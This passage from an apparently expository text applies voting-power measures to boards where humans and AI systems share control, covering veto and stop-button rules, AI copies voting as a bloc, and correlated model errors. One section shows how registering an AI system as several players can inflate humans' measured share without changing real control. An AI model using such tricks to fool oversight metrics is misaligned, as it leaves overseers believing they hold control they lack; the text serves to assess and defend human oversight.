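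These zeros would be badly misleading in an assessment of control. In a quarter of cases, each AI system still decides whether the action happens, and if both refuse, the supervisor cannot act. When the concern is whether a human's decision changes what an AI system does, the relevant idea is influence, and the absolute Banzhaf measure is the natural starting point. A prize index suits questions such as how an operator and the suppliers of its AI systems might divide the profits of a joint service.

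An absolute measure also shows when a rule change reduces every member's power. Each of three members has a Banzhaf measure of 1/2 under majority rule but only 1/4 under unanimity. The Shapley–Shubik index is 1/3 in both cases, as it must be for any three members with equal roles. The absolute Banzhaf measure still combines the ability to get an action approved with the ability to stop it, which Coleman measured separately.

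### When more players agree than the rule requires

If all three players in the supervisor game join, either M1 or M2 could withdraw alone without changing the result. Neither has a swing, although the action would have failed if both had withdrawn. The same happens whenever a majority is larger than necessary. When all five members of a board approve a proposal that needs three votes, none of them is decisive, yet it seems wrong to say that none of them contributed to the outcome. Such outcomes are *overdetermined*, and counting swings gives no credit for them.

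Abizadeh and Vetta (2021), in *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates*, therefore add partial credit. They consider every *division*, meaning every way the votes can fall, and give each player an *efficacy* in it:

1. A player who voted against the outcome has efficacy 0.
2. A player whose change of vote would reverse the outcome has efficacy 1.
3. Any other player has the average of the efficacies that the player would have in a set of neighbouring divisions. These are the divisions in which one member of the successful side has changed sides and the outcome is still the same.

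The third rule refers to efficacies in other divisions, so the measure is recursive. We can also compute efficacy with a random walk that removes superfluous members from the successful side one at a time, at random, until nobody else can leave without reversing the outcome. A player's efficacy is the chance of still being there at the end. When five board members agree and three are enough, each has an efficacy of 3/5.

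The *recursive measure* is a voter's average efficacy over all divisions, of which the supervisor game has eight. The supervisor has efficacy 1 in the six divisions where its vote is decisive. If all three refuse, the walk ends with only the supervisor decisive in two cases out of three and with the two AI systems decisive in the third, so the supervisor's efficacy is 2/3. If only the supervisor consents, it is on the unsuccessful side and gets 0. The total is 20/3, which divided by 8 gives a score of 5/6. M1 has efficacy 1 in the two divisions where it is decisive, 1/2 when all three join, 1/3 when all three refuse, and 0 in the other four. Its total is 17/6, which divided by 8 gives 17/48, or about 0.35. Its Banzhaf measure is 0.25.

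Another argument for the recursive measure is how it treats players with a veto, such as the supervisor. In *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power*, Abizadeh and Vetta (2022) set out five conditions on how a measure should treat these players. The Banzhaf measure violates four of the five, the Shapley–Shubik index violates two, and the recursive measure satisfies all five. Abizadeh and Vetta also invented the recursive measure, so this result is weaker evidence than an independent test would be.

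In *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?*, Abizadeh uses partial efficacy to argue that members of a permanent minority have less voting power than others even when every vote has equal weight, because there is power in numbers. In *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, Ingham and Kolodny (2023) reply with a case in which 2,000,001 white voters always support white supremacy and 1,000,000 black voters always oppose it. Each white voter has an efficacy of about 0.75 when voting yes and 0 when voting no. But a single black voter who switched to yes would join the same majority and have almost the same efficacy, so a black voter's options are worth practically the same as a white voter's.

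One finds a difference only by assuming that if one white voter had voted no, the causes of that vote would have made the other white voters vote no too. Ingham and Kolodny reject this reasoning with the example of Jones, who prays for rain only on mornings when the newspaper forecasts it. Rain is likely whenever he prays, but he has no power to make it rain. To measure his power, we must keep the weather fixed and change only what he does.

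They also construct an electorate of five in which one voter is usually in the minority but sometimes casts the decisive vote. If this voter does so in more than 3 out of 23 cases (about 13 per cent) but fewer than half, partial efficacy ranks them above a member of the usual majority.

The reply objects to using partial efficacy with information about how people vote. It does not dispute the recursive measure as a score for the rules alone. Its argument about counterfactuals still applies to AI systems. If two copies of a model always vote alike, one copy's vote predicts the other's, but this does not show that changing one vote would change the other.

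Partial credit may be better suited to judging a past decision than to measuring control. Felsenthal and Machover (2008), in *A Note on Measuring Voters’ Responsibility*, propose a separate measure for a single vote that has already taken place. Credit for superfluous votes makes it harder to tell whether a supervisor's choice can change the result. The effectivity table already shows that M1 and M2 can stop the action as a coalition, even in a division where neither has a swing alone.

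### Computing the scores

For a handful of players, the simplest method is enumeration, which checks every coalition. Napel points out that whole numbers written in binary are a convenient way to list the coalitions. With five players, 21 is 10101 in binary and represents the coalition of the first, third and fifth. Each additional player doubles the work. With 30 players, enumeration must check 2²⁹, or about 537 million, coalitions of the others for each player.

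Weighted games allow a shortcut, because a swing depends only on the total weight of the others. To count how many coalitions have each total, multiply a factor (1 + xʷ) for every other player, where w is that player's weight. For the supervisor, the two AI systems give

(1 + x)(1 + x) = 1 + 2x + x²

so one coalition has weight 0, two have weight 1 and one has weight 2. The supervisor, with a weight of 2 and a quota of 3, has a swing when the others have 1 or 2, which makes 2 + 1 = 3 swings out of 4. For M1 the product is (1 + x²)(1 + x) = 1 + x + x² + x³, and only the single coalition with weight 2 gives a swing. Irwin Mann and Shapley used this method for the US Electoral College in 1962. With 50 players whose weights are whole numbers up to 100, it takes fewer than 250,000 additions to score one player on the Banzhaf measure, while enumeration would go through 2⁴⁹, or about 563 trillion,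 coalitions.

The shortcut loses its advantage when the weights are very large numbers with few repeated totals, and there is probably no fast exact method for all such games. For the Banzhaf measure, the difficulty comes from counting swings. In a game with quota q + 1, a player with weight 1 has a swing exactly when the weights of the other coalition members add up to q. Counting that player's swings therefore means counting the ways to pick numbers from a list so that they add up to q, and computer scientists believe this problem has no efficient general solution.

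Computing either index is complete for #P, the class of counting problems whose individual solutions are easy to check. *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison* (Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra, 2008) tightens the earlier result for the Shapley–Shubik index. It also proves that even telling which of two weighted games gives a player the higher score is hard. This problem is complete for PP, a class at least as hard as NP. A regulator would face it when checking only whether a new rule gives a human overseer more power than the old one. These results concern the worst case, and for a committee of ten the computation is trivial.

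For larger bodies, sampling usually gives a good enough answer. Draw coalitions of the other players at random, check whether the player has a swing at each, and take the proportion. Acharya, Mukherjee and Sahoo (2018), in *Approximation of Banzhaf indices and its application to voting games*, use Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average of random observations strays from its true value, to work out the sample size. For an error below ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

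m ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

coalitions. For an error below 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, which gives ln(40)/0.0002 = 18,444.4, so 18,445 coalitions are enough. The number of players does not enter the formula, so the sample size is the same for 20 members as for 20,000. The formula also works for the Shapley–Shubik index if one samples orders of the players instead of coalitions.

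The guarantee is conservative. Acharya and colleagues tested the method on a voting rule for 18 European countries, with a target error of 0.01 and 99 per cent confidence. They averaged 20 runs, and no normalised value was off by more than 0.00033.

The guarantee covers one player at a time. To estimate the index of every member of a five-person board to within 0.01, with 95 per cent confidence overall, δ for each must be 0.01, which raises the sample to 26,492 coalitions per member. Reducing the error below 0.001 for a single player takes about 1.84 million coalitions.

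Sampling is weakest at telling a rarely decisive player from a dummy. If a human overseer has no swing in 18,445 random coalitions, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true Banzhaf measure is below about 0.00016, but not that it is zero. Proving that the overseer is a dummy requires examining the rule itself, as with Luxembourg.

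## Separating the power to force from the power to block

Suppose a human and an AI system share control of a launch. Under a *consent rule*, the launch goes ahead only if both agree. Under a *trigger rule*, either can launch alone. The human can prevent a launch under the consent rule but not under the trigger rule, where the AI system can launch without the human's agreement. Yet the human scores 1/2 on both the Banzhaf measure and the Shapley–Shubik index under either rule.

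In weighted form, the consent rule is [2; 1, 1] and the trigger rule is [1; 1, 1]. The human has a swing under the consent rule only if the AI system has joined, and under the trigger rule only if it has not, so each rule gives the human a swing in one of two cases. Each player's Shapley–Shubik index is 1/2 under both rules because the players have equal roles.

A stop button is meant to let a human prevent something, so a score that is the same for both of these rules is a poor test of a stop button.

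### The dual game

Every simple game has a *dual*, in which a coalition wins exactly when the players outside it cannot win the original game. In symbols, v*(S) = 1 − v(N \ S), where N is the set of all players and N \ S contains those outside S. The winning coalitions of the dual are the *blocking coalitions* of the original game. The consent rule and the trigger rule are duals of each other, because either player alone can block a launch under the consent rule, while blocking one under the trigger rule takes both players.

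*Enumeration of weighted games with minimum and an analysis of voting power* (2013) obtains the dual of a weighted game with whole-number weights by keeping the weights and changing the quota from q to T − q + 1, where T is the total weight. The supervisor game [3; 2, 1, 1] becomes [2; 2, 1, 1], since the supervisor can block alone and the two AI systems can block together.

A player's score on either index is always the same in a game and in its dual:

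1. Suppose player i has a swing at coalition S in the dual. Let T be the coalition of all players other than i who are outside S.
2. S loses the dual, so the players outside it, who are T and i, win the original game. S wins the dual once i joins, so T alone loses the original game. Player i therefore has a swing at T in the original game.
3. The same reasoning works in reverse, so every swing in one game corresponds to exactly one swing in the other. The number of swings is equal, and so is the Banzhaf measure.
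4. If S has s members, T has n − s − 1. Replacing s with n − s − 1 in the Shapley–Shubik weight s!(n − s − 1)!/n! only exchanges the two factorials. Matching swings have equal weights, so the Shapley–Shubik index is equal too.

*On the inverse power index problem* (2012) states the same result but justifies it too loosely, by claiming that the same coalitions are swings for a player in both games. The launch rules are a counterexample, because the human's swing is at the coalition containing only the AI system under one rule and at the empty coalition under the other. The result still holds because each of a player's swings in one game can be paired with a swing for that player in the other.

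Kurz and Napel (2018), in *The roll call interpretation of the Shapley value*, show how the Shapley–Shubik index combines the two kinds of power. Players vote yes or no in a random order, and the pivotal player is the one whose vote settles the result, either by securing the majority or by making it impossible. A player's chance of being pivotal equals the Shapley–Shubik index in every game if and only if the votes are *exchangeable*, meaning the probability of a pattern of votes depends only on how many players vote yes. Votes are exchangeable, for example, when everyone is certain to vote no. Under the consent rule, the first voter then settles the result, and the human goes first half the time.

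Abe (2026), in *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games*, takes as an axiom that a player must score the same in a game and its dual. Given this axiom, the transfer axiom need only apply to games in which no player has a veto, and the Shapley–Shubik index is still the only index that meets all the conditions. Requiring equal scores is reasonable for a measure of overall influence, since a decisive vote matters whichever way it goes, but it is wrong for a measure of control over a launch.

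Some games are their own duals, meaning that the coalitions that can force a decision are exactly those that can block it. *The topology of simple games* (2025) states that this happens exactly when every split of the players into two sides leaves one side winning and the other not. The five-seat board meets this condition under majority rule. The consent rule fails it because neither player wins alone, and the trigger rule fails it because each player does. Rules that let two opposing sides both win are unusual, but they exist. Napel mentions parliaments in which less than a majority can set up a commission of inquiry. An emergency stop that anyone on site can press is another example.

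In a yes-or-no vote, a coalition that the others need in order to win can defeat a proposal by voting no. Other procedures don't guarantee this. In the example of two people who put on white or blue shirts at the same moment, neither can force the shirts to match, so each counts as a blocking coalition against a match, but neither can force a mismatch. To find out who can stop a launch in a procedure with moves other than votes, an analyst should use the effectivity table's "no launch" column, not the dual of its "launch" column.

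### Coleman's three measures

James Coleman's remedy was to divide the same swings by different totals. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, also considered the power of the whole body to act. Let η be the number of a player's swings and w the number of winning coalitions among all 2ⁿ coalitions. The three measures are:

- **Power of the body to act:** A = w/2ⁿ, the share of all coalitions that win.
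- **Power to prevent action:** P = η/w, the share of winning coalitions that would lose if the player left.
- **Power to initiate action:** I = η/(2ⁿ − w), the player's swings divided by the number of losing coalitions.

Felsenthal and Machover restate Coleman's three measures as probabilities, assuming that each voter decides by tossing a fair coin. A is the probability that a proposal passes. P is the probability that a player's vote is decisive given that the proposal has passed, and I is the same probability given that it has failed.

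Under the consent rule, one of the four coalitions wins and three lose. The human has one swing, so P is 1/1 and I is 1/3. Under the trigger rule, three coalitions win and only the empty one loses. The human again has one swing, so P is 1/3 and I is 1/1. In the supervisor game, three of the eight coalitions win and the supervisor has a swing in each, so P is 3/3 and I is 3/5.

| Game and player | Banzhaf measure | Prevent (P) | Initiate (I) | Body's power to act (A) |
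|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent rule, human | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Trigger rule, human | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Supervisor game, supervisor | 3/4 | 1 | 3/5 | 3/8 |
| Supervisor game, M1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 3/8 |

The indices P and I swap values between a game and its dual, because the dual has as many winning coalitions as the original has losing ones, and each player has the same number of swings in both.

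The Banzhaf measure is the harmonic mean of P and I, which is 2 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. For any player with at least one swing,

1/P + 1/I = w/η + (2ⁿ − w)/η = 2ⁿ/η

and 2 divided by 2ⁿ/η is η/2ⁿ⁻¹, the Banzhaf measure. For the supervisor, this is 2/(1 + 5/3) = 3/4. The harmonic mean is the same whichever of the two values is larger, which is why the measure cannot distinguish the launch rules.

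Napel calls Coleman's measures inessential rescalings of the Banzhaf measure, while Felsenthal and Machover hold that they contain important additional information. Within a single game, Napel is right. P divided by I equals (1 − A)/A for every player with a swing, so P and I rank the players identically, and rescaling either to sum to 1 gives the normalised Banzhaf index. But A varies between games, and a designer choosing between a consent rule and a trigger rule is comparing games. The Banzhaf measures alone do not determine A, as the launch rules show.

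P is 1 exactly when every winning coalition needs the player, so the player can block the action alone. I is 1 exactly when the player can force the action alone. A losing coalition that contains the player adds to I's denominator but can never add a swing, so I can reach 1 only if every coalition containing the player wins, including the player alone. In both cases the player has enforcement power regardless of the coin tosses, whereas values between 0 and 1 depend on them.

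A voter with a veto can have a tiny Banzhaf measure. Suppose a launch needs the consent of a human and nine AI systems. The human's vote changes the outcome in only one of the 512 ways the AI systems can vote, so the human's Banzhaf measure is about 0.002, although P, the power to block, is 1. If any of the ten could launch alone, the human's Banzhaf measure would be the same, but P would be 1/1,023 and I, the power to force, would be 1. The human's Shapley–Shubik index is 1/10 under both rules.

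Coleman found a similar situation in the UN Security Council, which he described as nearly immobilised from the start and weakened further by its enlargement. We can check this by counting coalitions, ignoring abstentions. The original council of eleven needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members, so 57 of its 2,048 coalitions won, or 2.8 per cent. The present council of fifteen needs nine votes, again including all five permanent members, so 848 of its 32,768 coalitions win, or 2.6 per cent. A permanent member's veto now gives it a P of 1, but its I is only 0.027 and its Banzhaf measure only 0.052.

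### How the quota moves the measures

Raising the quota can turn winning coalitions into losing ones but never the reverse, so the body's power to act falls or stays the same. A higher quota also tends to make blocking easier than initiating. The distinction between the two can matter even when the quota is exactly half the votes, as it is under the trigger rule, where P is 1/3 and I is 1. *Coalitions & Voting Power in the Greek Parliament of 2012* (2018) is therefore too narrow in stating that the distinction matters only for quotas above 50 per cent. For that reason it uses Coleman's measures only for the presidential election, which had a 60 per cent quota.

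A higher quota also does not give every member more power to prevent action. On the Nassau County board, 32 of the 64 coalitions win with a quota of 16, but only 23 win with a quota of 19.

| Supervisor | P and I with a quota of 16 | P with a quota of 19 | I with a quota of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each Hempstead supervisor | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| North Hempstead | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Oyster Bay | 0 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
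| Each of the two cities | 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The Hempstead supervisors gain power to prevent action and lose power to initiate it. North Hempstead loses power of both kinds because Oyster Bay and the cities now share the decisive positions.

The founders of the International Monetary Fund argued over this trade-off. Leech (2002), in *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund*, recounts that the American plan required four fifths of the votes for major decisions, which gave the United States a veto with its 33 per cent. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation, warned in 1943 that the same rule would let small groups block American proposals. Gold-producing countries, for example, might stop the United States from raising the gold value of the dollar. In 1969 the Fund raised the requirement to 85 per cent so that the United States could reduce its contribution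 and keep its veto. Leech applied Coleman's measures to the votes of 1999 and agreed with Keynes, concluding that the 85 per cent rule left the United States with little more than its veto. He recommended simple majorities for every decision.

Petróczy (2026), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, calculated the normalised Banzhaf index of all 191 members of the Fund's Board of Governors for every threshold from 50 to 87 per cent. The United States has 16.49 per cent of the votes. Its index is 23.26 per cent at a threshold of 50 per cent, but 16.93 per cent at 58 per cent. The indices match the members' voting weights most closely at 58 or 59 per cent, depending on the distance measure used.

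This closer match makes the board less able to act, which the normalised index does not measure. With a simple majority, about half of all coalitions win. Petróczy finds that only 26.16 per cent win at a quota of 58 per cent, and only 23.28 per cent at 59 per cent. If A is the share of coalitions that win, each member's power to prevent is (1 − A)/A times its power to initiate, or 2.8 times at 58 per cent and 3.3 times at 59 per cent.

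When a decision needs 85 per cent of the votes, the index also fails to show who has a veto. The United States and Japan both score 2.90 per cent, but the United States can block the decision alone because the other members hold only 83.51 per cent of the votes. Japan holds 6.14 per cent, so the others can reach 85 per cent without it.

Coleman's power to prevent barely separates the two countries either. Because the United States has a veto, it has a swing in every winning coalition. Dividing another member's index by the American one therefore gives that member's P. Even allowing for rounding, Japan's P is at least 0.996. Brazil, with 2.22 per cent of the votes, has a P of about 0.89. If members voted by tossing fair coins, they would rarely reach a majority this large. When they did, nearly all the large members would usually have voted yes, with few votes to spare, so losing Japan would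 almost always defeat the proposal. But P describes coalitions formed by chance. If the other members were determined to act, Japan could not stop them.

### What to report

Anyone who scores a decision procedure should therefore give P and I separately and name the outcome that counts as the action, because "prevent" and "initiate" are ambiguous without it. Under the consent rule, the human has P = 1 and I = 1/3 if the action is "launch", but P = 1/3 and I = 1 if the action is "cancel the launch", although the procedure and the human's position in it are the same. With more than two possible outcomes, each set of outcomes needs its own pair of values.

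The report should also state whether each value is exactly 1 before rounding. For a launch that needs the supervisor's consent, a complete entry would read "Action: launch. Supervisor: prevent 1 (exact, can block alone), initiate 3/5. Power of the body to act: 3/8." If the rule changed so that the two AI systems could also launch together without the supervisor, the game would become a three-player majority vote. The supervisor would lose its veto, its prevent and initiate values would both be 1/2, and the entry would no longer include the word "exact".

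## Deciding who counts as one player

The five-seat board of three humans and two AI systems adopts a proposal if it gets three yes votes. Under this rule, the humans hold 60, 50 or 100 per cent of the voting power, depending on which members the analyst counts as one player.

With five separate players, H1 has a swing when exactly two of the other four have joined, which happens in 6 of their 16 coalitions. By symmetry, every member has a Banzhaf measure of 6/16 = 0.375 and a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/5. The three humans therefore hold 60 per cent of the Shapley–Shubik total.

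Suppose M1 and M2 always vote alike. They then form a *bloc*, a group of players who always act alike and whom the analyst counts as one. The game becomes [3; 2, 1, 1, 1], with the bloc's weight listed first. In a random order of these four players, the bloc is pivotal if one or two humans come before it. That happens half the time, so the human share falls to 50 per cent. If the humans also vote as one, the game becomes [3; 3, 2]. The human bloc, with weight 3, wins alone, and the AI bloc is a dummy.

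| Players counted as one | Banzhaf: humans | Banzhaf: AI systems | Shapley–Shubik: humans | Shapley–Shubik: AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 each | 0.375 each | 1/5 each | 1/5 each |
| The AI systems | 0.25 each | 0.75 together | 1/6 each | 1/2 together |
| The humans, and the AI systems | 1 together | 0 together | 1 together | 0 together |

Each human's Banzhaf measure drops from 0.375 to 0.25 in the second row because M1 and M2 are on opposite sides in four of the six coalitions where H1 has a swing, and those four cannot form if M1 and M2 never disagree.

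A bloc can also include humans and AI systems. If H3 always follows the advice of M1 and M2, those three decide every vote, and H1 and H2 are dummies. The human share of power is then 100 per cent or 0, depending on whether the analyst attributes H3's vote to H3 or to the AI systems.

### Copies with votes

An AI system, unlike a human member, is easy to copy. Suppose the three humans sit with several copies of one AI system, each copy has a vote, and a decision needs more than half of all votes. The middle columns of this table give the humans' share of the Shapley–Shubik total under four groupings.

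| AI copies | All separate | Only humans as one | Only copies as one | Each side as one | What the humans can do together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 100% | 75% | 100% | Force and block |
| 2 | 60% | 100% | 50% | 100% | Force and block |
| 3 | 50% | 75% | 25% | 50% | Block only |
| 4 | 43% | 60% | 0% | 0% | Neither |

With four copies and three humans, a proposal needs four of the seven votes. The copies together can adopt or reject any proposal without human support, so the three humans together can neither force nor block a decision. Yet if all seven count as separate players, the humans still hold 3/7 of the total voting power.

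Each human also has a Banzhaf measure of 20/64, or about 0.31. A human has a swing only when the other six members split three against three, which can't happen if all four copies agree. The whole score therefore comes from cases in which the copies disagree. Napel notes that the fair-coin assumption behind the Banzhaf measure excludes any common bias or dependence among the voters, and copies of one system obviously have both.

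Merging only the humans makes the score more misleading. Their bloc has a swing unless the four copies all vote the same way, which happens in only 2 of 16 cases if each copy's vote is treated as an independent fair coin flip. The bloc's Banzhaf measure is therefore 14/16 = 0.875, even though it has no enforcement power.

A group's row in the effectivity table shows directly what the group can enforce, and we can read it without knowing whether the copies usually agree. Adding up individual scores does not measure this power, and neither does scoring the group as a bloc while treating its opponents as separate players.

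### What happens to the scores when players merge

Merging M1 and M2 on the five-seat board gives a bloc with a Banzhaf measure of 0.75, exactly 0.375 + 0.375. The same holds for any two players i and j in any simple game:

1. Take any coalition S of the other players. Player i can join S without j, which changes the result by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), or with j already there, which changes it by v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {j}).
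2. For player j, the two changes are v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) and v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}).
3. In the sum of all four, v(S ∪ {i}) and v(S ∪ {j}) cancel. What remains is 2[v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S)], twice the change that the merged player makes by joining S.
4. Adding up over every S and dividing by 2ⁿ⁻¹ gives β(i) + β(j). The factor 2 turns the divisor into 2ⁿ⁻², which is the right one for the merged player, because the new game has n − 1 players.

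*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) calls this property *2-efficiency* and states that the Banzhaf value is the only probabilistic value that has it. Probabilistic values, which include the Shapley–Shubik index, are averages of what a player adds to each coalition.

The property applies to merging two players at a time. The three humans' separate measures add up to 1.125, which can't be a probability, while their bloc has a measure of 1. Merging H1 and H2 first gives the pair a measure of 0.75 but lowers H3's from 0.375 to 0.25, so merging H3 with the pair gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. There is probably no fast general way to tell whether a bloc of three or more players has a measure greater than the sum of its members' separate measures. Rey and Rothe (2013), in *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games is Hard for Probabilistic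 Polynomial Time*, prove that this question is PP-complete for the Banzhaf measure even when only three players of equal weight merge.

Even for a bloc of two players, the Shapley–Shubik value can differ from the sum of the members' separate values. M1 and M2 have a total of 2/5 as separate players and 1/2 as a bloc. When three players must all agree, two of them have a total of 2/3 as separate players but only 1/2 as a bloc.

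Splitting a player's votes between two identities can also change its power. In *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*, Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014) take three players with 2 votes each and split one into two players with 1 vote each. Before the split, that player's Shapley–Shubik index is 1/3 whether the quota is 4, 5 or 6. Afterwards, the two new players' combined index is still 1/3 with a quota of 4, but it falls to 1/6 with a quota of 5 and rises to 1/2 with a quota of 6. On either the Shapley–Shubik or the normalised Banzhaf index, splitting in two can at most double a player's share, but it can cut the share by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of players.

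If a regulator required humans to hold a minimum share of the power, the operator of an AI system could get around the rule by registering the system as several players. Suppose one AI system has four votes and three humans have one vote each. The Shapley–Shubik index then assigns all the power to the AI system. If the operator registers it as four systems with one vote each, the humans' share rises from 0 to 3/7, although the operator still controls the same four votes. Aziz and colleagues consider such false identities virtually impossible to detect in open anonymous settings like the internet.

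A player can also take over another player's votes. By the rule for pairs, this never lowers the first player's Banzhaf measure, because it adds the other player's measure, which is at least 0. Felsenthal and Machover proved that it never lowers the Shapley–Shubik index either. It can lower the normalised Banzhaf index. *False name manipulations in weighted voting games* (2009) gives a case where taking over a smaller player leads to a higher normalised index than taking over a larger one. The weights are 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1, and the quota is 9. The first player reaches 0.400 by absorbing the other player with 3 votes but 0.412 by absorbing the one with 2. The corresponding absolute Banzhaf measures are 0.5 and 0.4375, so the reversal comes from the normalisation.

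### Groups fixed in advance

A bloc's score does not show how its members share the power. In 1977 Guillermo Owen proposed a way to model this sharing. The analyst starts by dividing the players into groups, called *a priori unions*. Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide (2025), in *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes*, describe the model as bargaining on two levels. The unions first bargain with each other as single players in a *quotient game*, and each union then divides its gains among its members.

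The *Owen value* adapts the Shapley–Shubik index to this model. It is the share of orders in which a player is pivotal, counting only orders that keep the members of each union next to each other. For a player in a union of p members, with m unions in all, it weights a swing by

[s!(m − s − 1)!/m!] × [r!(p − r − 1)!/p!]

where s is the number of other unions that have already joined and r is the number of the player's own partners who have. The *Banzhaf–Owen value*, for which Davila-Pena, Saavedra-Nieves and Casas-Méndez (2024), in *On the influence of dependent features in classification problems*, give the full formula, weights every such swing by 1/2ᵐ⁻¹ × 1/2ᵖ⁻¹. In both cases the other unions join whole or not at all, while the player's own partners can join one by one.

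If M1 and M2 form a union on the five-seat board and each human stands alone, the Owen value is 1/4 for each AI system and 1/6 for each human. The Banzhaf–Owen value is 0.375 for each AI system and 0.25 for each human. On both measures, the AI bloc's score is divided equally between its two members.

If the three humans also form a union, each has an Owen value of 1/3, and the AI systems have 0. Each human's Banzhaf–Owen value is only 0.25, so the three add up to 0.75 even though their union can decide everything. This index assumes that H2, H3 and the AI systems as a bloc each join independently with probability 1/2, which gives eight equally likely cases. H1 has a swing in two of them, when both partners have joined and the AI systems have not, and when the AI systems have joined and neither partner has. The Owen value avoids the shortfall because the members' values always add up to their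 union's value in the quotient game.

Kępczyński and Skibski (2025), in *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*, object to both summing and merging. In their example, A and B together produce one unit of a good, and C and D together produce another. Both methods give the pair A and B the same score as the pair A and C, although losing A and C would stop all production and losing A and B would stop only half. Kępczyński and Skibski propose removing a group's members one at a time and adding up the score each has when it leaves. This gives the three humans facing four copies a score of 1/7 + 1/6 + 1/5, or about 0.51. The method is sensible for measuring the damage a group's absence would do, but it gives a substantial score to a group that can't block anything.

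Owen's model of unions also makes the strong assumption that part of one union can't ally with only part of another, as Mascareñas-Pazos and colleagues point out. Dividing the five-seat board into a human union and an AI union therefore rules out H1 and H2 siding with M1 against H3 and M2.

### Players who will not cooperate

Instead of tying players together, an analyst can assume that some of them will never join the same coalition. *The Cost of Principles* (Bachrach and Kohli, 2014) links each pair of compatible players in a graph and counts only coalitions in which every pair is compatible. In its example, parties A, B and C have 100 seats each and a government needs 150. If A and B refuse to govern together, C's share of power rises from 1/3 to 1/2 on both the Shapley–Shubik and normalised Banzhaf indices, while A and B get 1/4 each.

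See and colleagues leave incompatible coalitions out of the count. If these coalitions counted as losing, a player could turn a winning coalition into a losing one by joining it, which would make some scores negative. An older approach, which *The topology of simple games* traces to Roger Myerson, uses a graph of who communicates with whom. In that approach, two players with no direct link can still join the same coalition if a third player connects them.

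When some parties refuse to work together, parties that do not refuse can gain power. *Weighted simple games and the topology of simplicial complexes* (2022) recalculates the Banzhaf indices of the parties in a parliament after excluding such pairs, and some of the indices rise.

On the five-seat board, suppose the two AI systems, M1 and M2, will never support the same proposal. Each human then has five swings and each AI system has three, so the humans' share of the normalised Banzhaf index rises from 60 to 71 per cent. The share rises because the assumption excludes the coalitions in which both AI systems and one human overrule the other two humans. If the two systems do cooperate, those coalitions are as strong as before. Relying on this assumption in a safety assessment is therefore risky unless something actually prevents the cooperation.

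Pitz and Ferraz (2026), in *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices*, replace the choice between allowed and barred coalitions with a degree of *cohesion*. In the simplest version of their Banzhaf index, the chance that a player's coalition forms is proportional to its cohesion. Suppose a coalition has cohesion 1 if it contains both AI systems or neither, and k if it contains just one. Of the 16 coalitions that H1 could join, eight have cohesion 1 and two of those give H1 a swing, while the other eight have cohesion k and four of those do. H1's score is therefore

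(2 + 4k)/(8 + 8k)

This is 0.375 when k = 1, where all coalitions are equally likely, and approaches 0.25 as k approaches 0, where the AI systems act as a bloc.

The same calculation works with an observed rate of agreement. If M1 and M2 vote alike with probability r, agreeing on yes as often as on no, and the humans vote by tossing fair coins, H1 decides with probability r/4 + (1 − r)/2 = 1/2 − r/4. At 90 per cent agreement, H1's score is 0.275, close to the bloc value of 0.25.

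### When several AI instances are one player

The strongest reason to count several instances as one player is that someone can set all their votes. If one operator controls four copies, they count as one player even if they usually disagree, because the operator can make them vote the same way. The operator, who may be human, then holds the bloc's power. If an employee writes the instructions for all four copies on the seven-seat board, the human share of 0 per cent in the table is misleading, because that employee decides every proposal.

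Shared weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds, are by themselves weaker evidence that copies of a model should count as one player. Copies with the same weights and input and no randomness in their output must vote alike, but different instructions, different documents or random sampling can lead them to vote differently. Even so, a flaw in the weights that leads one copy to approve a dangerous proposal is present in every other copy, so the copies are poor checks on one another.

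Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent votes either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent for random guessing. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent for random guessing. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

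Looking only at errors was a good choice, because agreement on correct answers is weak evidence of a bloc. Three competent humans will all reject an obviously bad proposal without being one. The same problem makes a second result harder to interpret. In a simulation, up to 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen model. With 20 firms, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 per cent if the rankings had been random and independent. Some of that gap must come from applicants who were weak, and some from firms that drew the same model.

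These figures come from different models answering test questions and rating job applicants, so they can't supply the value of r for copies of one model on a real board. The most useful record for estimating that value would be votes on contested proposals, where independent judges would often disagree. Even a high r justifies only a lower score for the humans, because agreement alone does not show whether one instance influences the others or they all respond to the same evidence.

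Experiments can separate these explanations. An evaluator could change one copy's instructions and see whether the other copies' votes change too, which would suggest that the copies communicate or influence each other. The evaluator could also change the instructions that all copies share, while keeping the proposals fixed, to see how far whoever writes those instructions can move the votes together. If the grouping is still uncertain, the assessment should give scores for each plausible grouping, along with what the humans can force and block if every AI votes against them.

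## Scoring decisions with more than two outcomes

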